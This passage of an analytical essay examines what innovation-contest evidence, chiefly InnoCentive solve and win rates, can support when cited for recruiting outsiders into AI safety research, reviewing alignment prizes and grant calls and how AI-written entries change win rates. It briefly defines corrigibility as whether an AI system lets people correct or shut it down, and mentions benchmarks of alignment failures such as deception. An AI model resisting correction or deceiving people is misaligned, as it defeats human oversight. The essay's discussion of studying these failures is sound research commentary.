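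| Do outsiders drive progress in the field? | All the field's problems, including those insiders solved without posting them | Every problem that firms did not post |

A firm deciding whether to post a problem needs to know how often similar problems get solved, not who will solve it. The InnoCentive data give a solve rate of 49 out of 166 overall and break it down by discipline, but narrower categories contain fewer cases. Nobody solved any of the 11 biochemistry problems, but if the true solve rate were 28%, all 11 would still go unsolved 2.7% of the time (0.72¹¹ ≈ 0.027). So the firm can't rule out that biochemistry problems are solved about as often as the rest.

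Solve rates from a different kind of contest could be very misleading. In *Innovation Experiments*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) report that 13 of the 15 algorithm challenges completed by their Harvard laboratory met their objectives. That is 87%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 98%. These were computing problems that the laboratory had helped to prepare, so InnoCentive's record of 1 in 13 on polymers would be a better guide for a firm with a polymer problem.

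A person deciding whether to enter has to weigh the chance of winning against the work. InnoCentive's prizes averaged about $22,000, and 4.6% of entries won. If the winning entries earned prizes of average size, an entry earned about $1,000 on average. Based on Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey, the average entry took about 37 hours, so entrants earned about $27 an hour. This figure is probably too high if the larger prizes were for harder problems. It is also an average over everyone who entered, and a physicist who recognises a familiar problem should expect to do better than one who is only curious.

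The calculation leaves out people who worked on a problem and never submitted anything, and there could be many of them. In *Can Innovators be Created?*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2018) describe a contest they ran for students at the University of California, San Diego, to design an app that helps people fall asleep. Of the 190 students who signed up, 17 submitted a project. Of the 78 who answered a survey afterwards, about 53 had spent some time on the problem, but only 12 had submitted anything. Counting only submissions would therefore miss more than three-quarters of the respondents who had tried. If outsiders abandon their attempts more often than insiders do, a win rate per submission makes their prospects look better than they are.

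To find out whether outsiders are better, researchers would have to compare them with insiders on the same problems. The InnoCentive survey had 320 respondents for 93 problems, about 3.4 per problem, which is too few for most such comparisons. It also lacks distance ratings for the other 673 people who submitted a solution.

The most important missing data are the distances for the roughly 13,700 people who opened a problem statement but didn't enter. Including these people could reverse the result, as in the earlier example where outsiders won more often only because so few of them entered. Distance is known for only about 2% of everyone who opened a statement, and the interests people ticked are a poor substitute.

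Accounting for effort can also change which group looks better. Suppose outsiders win 6% of their attempts and spend 60 hours on each, while insiders win 5% and spend 25 hours. Outsiders win more often per attempt, but insiders win twice as often per hour (2 wins per 1,000 hours against 1). The firm may prefer the rate per attempt because it pays only for solutions, while someone planning a year of research should prefer the rate per hour. In the InnoCentive survey, hours and distance were almost unrelated, so the choice of measure probably makes little difference there.

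The InnoCentive data can't show whether outsiders drive progress in a field, because most of a field's problems never reach a contest. In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 problems, outsiders took two-thirds of the contest wins but produced only about 3% of all solutions.

*Innovations are disproportionately likely in the periphery* comes closer to a fair denominator because it also counts papers without innovations, which lets it measure a true rate. It analyses more than 6,000 documents, including every paper published in evolutionary medicine, and defines an innovation as new language or ideas that persisted. Innovations were more likely at the edge of the field's network, which links papers that cite the same sources. But a paper at the edge may have an author from the centre of the field, and someone can solve an important problem without introducing new language. The analysis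 also omits unpublished failures.

### A study that could settle the question

A better study would begin with a firm's full list of research problems, before its staff had solved the easy ones. Researchers would draw a random sample and keep every sampled problem in the analysis, solved or not. The firm might object to paying prizes for problems it could solve itself. To reduce the cost, it could include some problems its staff had recently solved but not published, as long as the judges didn't know those solutions.

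Before the contest opened, people with no stake in the result would then rate each potential solver's distance from each problem, using the solver's training, publications and work history. Rating this early would keep the ratings from depending on who won. The researchers could also ask solvers to rate their own distance when they first read the problem, to see how closely the two ratings agree.

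Next, the researchers would randomly divide both insiders and outsiders into two groups. They would invite the first group to enter if they wished, and assign the second to work on a particular problem for a fixed number of paid hours. The assigned group would show whether insiders or outsiders do better when everyone has to try. The invited group would show how many solutions a firm gets per invitation, and whether inviting outsiders is worthwhile. Comparing invited and assigned outsiders would show how much of their success depends on choosing their own problems.

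The contest website would record everyone who opened a problem, started work, gave up or submitted, and how many hours they spent. Judges would score every entry without knowing who wrote it. Some judges should come from outside the firm, in case its own scientists prefer ideas they haven't already tried.

The study would have to be large. Suppose the true win rates were 4% at the near end of the distance scale and 9% at the far end, as the survey very roughly suggests. Researchers would need about 380 entries from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At ten entries per problem, that means 76 problems, even if every entrant came from one end of the scale or the other. A more typical gap, such as 5.5% against 7%, would take about 4,100 entries per group, or 820 problems. Having scores for every entry would reduce these numbers considerably,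 because scores also capture differences in quality among losing entries.

### What experiments have managed so far

No experiment on contests has done all of this. The study by Franke and colleagues comes closest to assigning people a distance from the problem, because it had carpenters, roofers and inline skaters all work on one another's safety gear. A larger group has more chances to produce an exceptional idea, so the researchers randomly dropped some carpenters and skaters to leave 71 people in each group.

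Even so, the study had 426 ideas from outsiders and 213 from insiders, because each person was an outsider to two of the three markets. If the groups had been equally good, outsiders would still have supplied about two-thirds of the best ideas. Franke and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing averages and percentiles instead of counting each group's top ideas.

After 103 students had signed up for the sleep app contest, Graff Zivin and Lyons invited 1,000 randomly selected students who hadn't, deliberately including a higher proportion of women. They offered each student $100 just for signing up, and 87 did. These recruits were less likely than the volunteers to be studying computer science or electrical engineering, the most relevant subjects.

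The recruits did about as well as the volunteers, with 8.1% submitting a project compared with 9.6%. But those rates are based on only 7 and 10 submissions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points lower for recruits to 6.5 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with almost no recruits submitting, or with recruits doing much better than volunteers.

The recruits' success rate also depends on the denominator. Seven submissions from 87 recruits is 8%, but seven from 1,000 offers is 0.7%. An organiser planning another round of offers would need the second figure. Neither figure describes outsiders in the sense used here, because everyone was studying engineering or computing.

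### What random assignment loses

Random assignment makes insiders and outsiders easier to compare, but it stops solvers from choosing problems they think they can solve. A crystallographer who recognises that her methods can solve a toxicology problem knows something useful that the researchers don't. If they assign her a polymer problem instead, they learn something about how crystallographers do on polymer problems, but they lose the toxicology solution she would have submitted.

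People may also work less hard on something they didn't choose. Boudreau and Lakhani describe an experiment in which more than 1,000 TopCoder programmers had ten days to write software that would choose the contents of a medical kit for space missions. The researchers paired people of similar skill and asked one person in each pair, chosen at random, whether they would rather compete alone or in a team. They then assigned both people to the option that person chose.

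People who chose to compete alone worked 14.92 hours on average, compared with 6.60 for people who competed alone without being given a choice. In teams, the averages were 11.57 and 8.97 hours. Some of those without a choice presumably got what they wanted anyway, so the gap between people who liked their arrangement and people who didn't may have been even larger. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, the benefit of letting people choose came entirely from extra effort, not from unobserved skill.

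These programmers chose how to work, but they all worked on the same problem. When people can choose their problem, they may bring relevant knowledge as well as extra effort, and an experiment that assigns problems loses both. The loss could be greater for outsiders, who probably find it harder than insiders to stay interested in a problem that means nothing to them. Paying everyone for the same number of hours would help with effort, but it wouldn't match people to problems they know something about.

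Boudreau and Lakhani argue that research on innovation shouldn't always eliminate self-selection, because who chooses to work on a problem may matter more than anything else about how an institution works. This is a good reason to randomise invitations as well as assignments.

### What a fair citation should state

Few writers who cite the InnoCentive finding have room for all these qualifications, but five items cover most of what a reader needs:

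| Item | For the InnoCentive study |
|---|---|
| Problem set | 166 problems, mostly in chemistry, that 26 firms chose to post between 2001 and 2005 |
| Solve rate | 49 of 166, or 29.5% |
| Entrants | 993 people who chose to submit a solution, of whom 320 gave complete survey answers |
| Distance measure | Solvers' own ratings from 1 to 7, which they gave after the contest |
| Comparison group | Entrants who answered the survey and had not won |

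In a survey of people who had entered InnoCentive contests, winners rated the problem about half a point further from their own field than losers did, on a seven-point scale. The difference was borderline statistically significant. Firms had declared only about 30% of the problems solved.

If there is room for only one qualification, it should state the comparison group, as in "Among people who chose to enter, those who felt further from the field were slightly more likely to win."

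## What can these findings support when cited for outsiders in AI safety?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Writers on AI safety seem to rarely cite the InnoCentive study directly. More often they argue generally that people from other fields could help, and funders include that argument in their calls for research. The contest findings support some of these claims, but not a general preference for outsiders.

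### What the calls claim

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to £1 million for alignment research. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomes people who are just beginning to explore the subject and says that solving the problem will take expertise from "researchers across many fields who may have never considered this topic before".

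Alignment needs outsiders only if some necessary part of the work depends on knowledge that current alignment researchers lack and can't easily pick up. Win rates can't show whether it does. Alignment could need economists even if 95% of economists' proposals failed and half of the specialists' succeeded. The crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem shows that one field can have a method another lacks, but not that alignment lacks a method some other field has.

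On the project's home page, UK AISI makes a weaker claim, that progress "won't come from one discipline alone". This is true if a second discipline contributes anything, which is very likely.

Other calls don't predict who will succeed. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the launch post for a pair of research contests, offered up to $100,000 for progress and said "Anyone can participate". In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, partly because applicants know things about themselves that they can't easily prove to a funder. That is a good argument for paying whoever succeeds, and it would hold even if most winners were specialists.

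None of these statements depends on outsiders having a higher win rate than insiders. A funder would need that stronger claim to justify preferring outsiders, for example by reserving grants for them.

### What the field's own contests show

Open calls in AI safety are a closer guide to outsiders in the field than chemistry contests are. Four of the five below are dated, because they ended before 2025 and before AI systems could do much of an entrant's work.

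The earliest of these contests was the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and had 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ways of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which roughly means training an AI model to answer straightforward questions honestly. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

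The Inverse Scaling Prize, also in 2022, was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organisers' paper, reports 99 submissions and 11 prizes, all of them third prizes. The earlier *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* gives "over 80 unique submissions", perhaps because some entries were duplicates.

The AI Alignment Awards asked for progress on goal misgeneralization and corrigibility. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Corrigibility is roughly whether an advanced system will let people correct it or shut it down. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest* reports 118 submissions, seven final prizes and five honourable mentions.

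The most recent is the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

| Call | Entries | Awards | Awards ÷ entries | What an award meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 99 | 17 | 17% | The organisers judged it good work on alignment |
| ELK prize | 197 | 32 | 16% | The organisers judged the proposal promising |
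| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | 11 | 11% | Larger models did worse on the task in the organisers' tests |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 | 6% | Judges saw a novel contribution |
| Alignment Project | over 800 | 60 | under 7.5% | Funders chose to pay for future research |

All five rates are above the 4.6% of InnoCentive entries that won, but this doesn't mean alignment is easier than chemistry. InnoCentive's seekers usually paid for something they judged to be a solution, while most of these organisers paid for work that seemed promising. The 32 ELK prizes didn't produce a solution. The Alignment Research Center later described a different open problem as central to its approach, so it was still working on the question. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still used ELK as an example of a task on which people struggle to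 supervise the work. ELK's 16% win rate therefore counts prizes, and would be zero out of one if it counted problems solved.

The Inverse Scaling Prize came closest to a test that didn't depend on judges' opinions, because the organisers ran each task on several families of models, including some they had held out. Even these results could stop holding for newer models, since a larger model later did better again on some of the tasks.

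### Entry dates and discouraged entrants

Win rates in these contests also depended on when people entered. In Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the organisers said they might publish a popular idea with a counterexample, a case in which the idea would fail. Later entries would then have to address that counterexample to be eligible. The organisers also kept discretion over the final decision.

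This probably made the contest harder as it went on. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists eight winners among 25 people, who sent in 30 proposals. If the final totals include that round and each of the eight won one prize, then 27% of the early proposals won, compared with 14% of the 167 later ones. The difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09), but the rule makes a real decline plausible. If outsiders heard about the contest later than the organisers' acquaintances did, they would have had a lower win rate even with equally good ideas.

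In the AI Alignment Prize, the share of entries that won rose from about 15% over the first three rounds to 40% in the last. The number of entries fell by three-quarters, so the win rate could have risen without anyone getting better at alignment. In a comment under the organisers' *Announcement* of the final winners, a past entrant suggested that about 30 people had tried early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to write. With only ten entries in the last round, the rise could also be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.07). But if the commenter was right, the win rate rose because newcomers left, which is the opposite of what the organisers wanted.

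Some prizes have no entrants. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) describes giving $75,000 over two rounds to about two dozen researchers for work they had already done. Harms chose the winners alone and deliberately passed over several of the best-known people in the subject, so that the money would go to researchers who hadn't yet "made it". A count showing few famous names among the winners would therefore reflect Harms's rule, not the ability of lesser-known researchers.

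The published totals for the five calls don't break entrants down by field, so they can't show whether outsiders did better or worse than insiders in any of them. The Alignment Research Center named its first eight winners without giving their fields, and AISI says only that its 60 projects span "mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more".

### The Alignment Project in detail

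The Alignment Project is the largest and most recent of the five, and AISI has published a good deal about how it worked.

Most firms that posted problems on InnoCentive did so after their own scientists had failed to solve them. UK AISI, by contrast, said when introducing the project's research agenda that it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. An unsolved problem isn't evidence that insiders failed if few of them have tried it. A newcomer who makes progress on a neglected problem has done something useful, but an experienced alignment researcher might have done the same in a month.

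In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI also wrote its problems for particular kinds of outsider. It sets out "discipline-specific questions" and suggests that readers go straight to their own area. This should help with a weakness of broadcast search, which is that people tend to ignore problems that look unfamiliar. But it also means that AISI had already worked out which discipline might help, which is often the hardest part, and that an economist who answers a question written for economists is working within their own field.

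The applicants had to pass several filters. They needed an eligible organisation behind them, although AISI usually offered to pair independent researchers with a host. They listed up to five relevant research outputs, and reviewers considered the team's expertise and track record. UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would consider career changers without much research experience case by case, but that approval was less likely without evidence of "successfully delivering work in the field".

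That answer is in some tension with the invitation to people who had never considered the topic. Both can be sensible, since a funder handing over £1 million has more reason to ask for a track record than a firm that pays only for a finished solution. But unlike InnoCentive's judges, AISI's reviewers knew who had written each entry. If unknown newcomers did badly with AISI, their ideas may have been weak, or reviewers may have doubted that they could deliver.

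If the funded researchers whom AISI and others have publicised are outsiders at all, it is mostly by field and seldom by status. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names three Stanford professors, including John Duchi, who works in statistics and electrical engineering. Another grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in AI and an adviser to the Alignment Project. Announcements tend to feature prominent researchers, so the people on the other projects may be different.

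Whether any of them is an outsider depends on the definition, which is hard to choose in a young field where most people who work on alignment trained in something else. If an outsider is anyone without a degree in the subject, nearly every applicant was one, and there are hardly any insiders to compare them with. If an outsider is someone who has never worked on alignment, Bengio's group doesn't qualify and the two economists may, but the economists stop being outsiders once they start the project. If AISI classified their question as economics, they were already insiders by discipline.

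The second definition is probably the most useful, provided that someone applies it on the day of the application. AISI's form asked for a link to a research profile and a problem statement of up to 500 words, but not for a home field or previous work on alignment. Researchers could estimate each applicant's distance from the problem by comparing the profile with the statement, using the kind of software that Ihl and colleagues used for nanotechnology. This would give them a distance for all 800 or so applicants, including those AISI rejected, which nobody ever had for InnoCentive's entrants.

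That would supply the missing denominator for grants, but it wouldn't show who made progress, because grants are awarded before the research is done. AISI recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months, so many of those it announced in February 2026 are still under way. Each has to end with a report on its findings, but the reports will cover only funded projects. The best comparison group may be the 41 applicants who were shortlisted but not funded. Like the funded applicants, they had passed the first review, and AISI had assigned each of them a researcher to help improve the proposal. If some of them went ahead with other funding, their results would help separate the value of the idea from the value of the grant.

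A second round could have collected the missing information from the start. AISI had planned to take applications for it in summer 2026, but according to UK AISI's later web page for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

Looser programmes have a wider gap between interest and participation. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a five-week attempt at the hardest parts of alignment. It got 298 sign-ups, but only about 15 people took part, largely because the programme started late and was somewhat disorganised. If one participant had produced something valuable, the success rate would have been 7% of participants or 0.3% of sign-ups. About half of the applicants had PhDs, so they weren't mostly amateurs.

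### When AI makes entries cheap

People who entered InnoCentive's contests between 2001 and 2005 had to write their own entries, whereas entrants today can ask an AI system to write theirs. This changes who enters, and therefore what a win rate measures.

Conference submissions can rise quickly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 in each of 2025 and 2026. In early November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665 papers, although the organisers had limited each author to five and had thought 1,200 to 1,600 submissions reasonable to expect. In *Explaining the New Policies*, they write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding them. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

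The organisers don't estimate how much of this growth came from newcomers, but they expect newcomers to screen their own papers less. Theoretical computer scientists know that STOC has a high bar and usually hold back papers that won't meet it, but people who don't know the field's standards can't be expected to do the same.

The cost of entering is another filter, and a rough calculation shows how much it matters. Someone who cares only about money should enter when the expected prize is worth more than the time:

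lowest chance worth entering for = hours of work × value of an hour ÷ prize

An InnoCentive entry took an average of 37 hours of work, and the average prize was $22,000. If an hour is worth $30, entering is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is at least about 5%. If an AI system cuts the work to half an hour, that minimum falls to about 0.07%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 insiders and 1,000 outsiders, if people entered only when their chance of winning was at least 5%, only those with a good match would enter, and entrants from both groups would win equally often. If the minimum were 0.07%, everyone would enter, including the 980 outsiders with a 0.1% chance. Outsiders would then win about one-eleventh as often as insiders, even though nobody's ability had changed.

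AI also changes people's ability. An outsider with a good AI system can draw on the routine methods of many fields, so someone who once had a 0.1% chance of solving a problem may now have a much better one. If that chance rose to 2%, the 980 outsiders without a match would produce about 20 solutions instead of one. The two effects push outsiders' win rate in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is larger. Either way, a person's distance from the field is now a weaker guide to the knowledge behind an entry. STOC's organisers suggest that every paper include a paragraph on how its authors used AI, and contest organisers who want to compare outsiders with insiders would need similar statements from entrants.

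AI systems can also do the work without an outside entrant. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers that searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them against ten measurable alignment failures, such as deception. The automated researchers' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from human ideas didn't improve the automated researchers' results.

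This contest was between AI and insiders, with no outsider group, and the AI systems could keep testing and revising their attempts against the benchmarks. Still, the result weakens one argument for open calls. A firm that broadcasts a problem hopes for many different attempts, and AI can now supply them when a computer can score them. The argument for asking people from other fields is probably stronger on problems like ELK, which have no such score, but plausible, useless entries are also hardest to spot on those problems.

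### Is a low win rate a reason not to ask?

An open call can be worth running even if nearly everyone loses. For the organiser, reading one more entry is worthwhile if

chance of success > cost of judging ÷ (value of a success − prize)

Suppose a real advance is worth $1 million to the organiser and the prize is $20,000. If judging an entry costs $200, an entry is worth judging when its chance of success is at least 1 in 4,900. The poorly matched outsiders in the example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance, are well above that threshold. If judging takes a senior researcher two days and costs $2,000, the threshold rises to 1 in 490, and their entries are no longer worth judging.

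Whether to invite outsiders depends less on how their win rate compares with insiders' than on how easily someone can check their answers. Checking can be a serious constraint in alignment. LessWrong's history of the AI Alignment Prize lists the organisers' time as one of the prize's two main bottlenecks, along with a lack of prestige. The same problem is growing in science generally. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge round 2 results* warns that AI-written research could make evaluation, rather than production, the limit on how fast knowledge grows.

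The formula assumes that judges recognise every success. If they sometimes approve bad entries, a large number of plausible ones takes up their time and also lowers the share of awards that go to real advances. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 entries contain a real advance, and that judges approve 80% of the real advances and 5% of everything else. They approve 8 good entries and about 50 bad ones, so 14% of the awards go to real advances. Now add 4,000 equally plausible AI-written entries that contain nothing new. The judges still approve 8 good entries, but they also approve about 250 bad ones, so the share falls to 3%.

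Organisers can respond by choosing problems with an automatic test, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did, which makes extra entries nearly harmless. They can use AI to help with judging, which STOC allows. Or they can make entering take more work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author had to upload a 20- to 30-minute talk by November 16, 2026, or the paper would count as withdrawn. Reviewers may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. The list of 1,665 papers dates from before the deadline, so the number under review may be lower.

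That rule suits a conference, where people come to discuss their work, but it might not suit a safety prize. If an outsider submits a correct solution that an AI system found, the organiser still has a correct solution even if the outsider can't explain it. But when nobody can check the solution directly, asking the entrant to explain and defend it may be one of the few useful tests left.

### Correcting a citation

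Someone who wanted to use the contest findings to argue for opening up AI safety might write this (the wording is invented, but it combines claims from the popular retellings):

> Research on InnoCentive shows that outsiders are better than experts at solving hard problems, so AI safety funders should favour people from outside the field.

The first half turns a small, borderline difference among people who chose to enter into a general fact. The second half doesn't follow even if the first is true, because a reason to let outsiders try is not a reason to prefer them. A fair version is longer:

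In a survey of people who entered InnoCentive's early contests, mostly in chemistry, those who rated a problem further from their own field were slightly more likely to have won. The result was borderline, and a later survey found no overall difference. Nobody has made the same comparison for AI safety. Firms declared only about 30% of the InnoCentive problems solved, but the contests still give funders a reason to let people from other fields submit ideas, especially when those ideas are easy to check.
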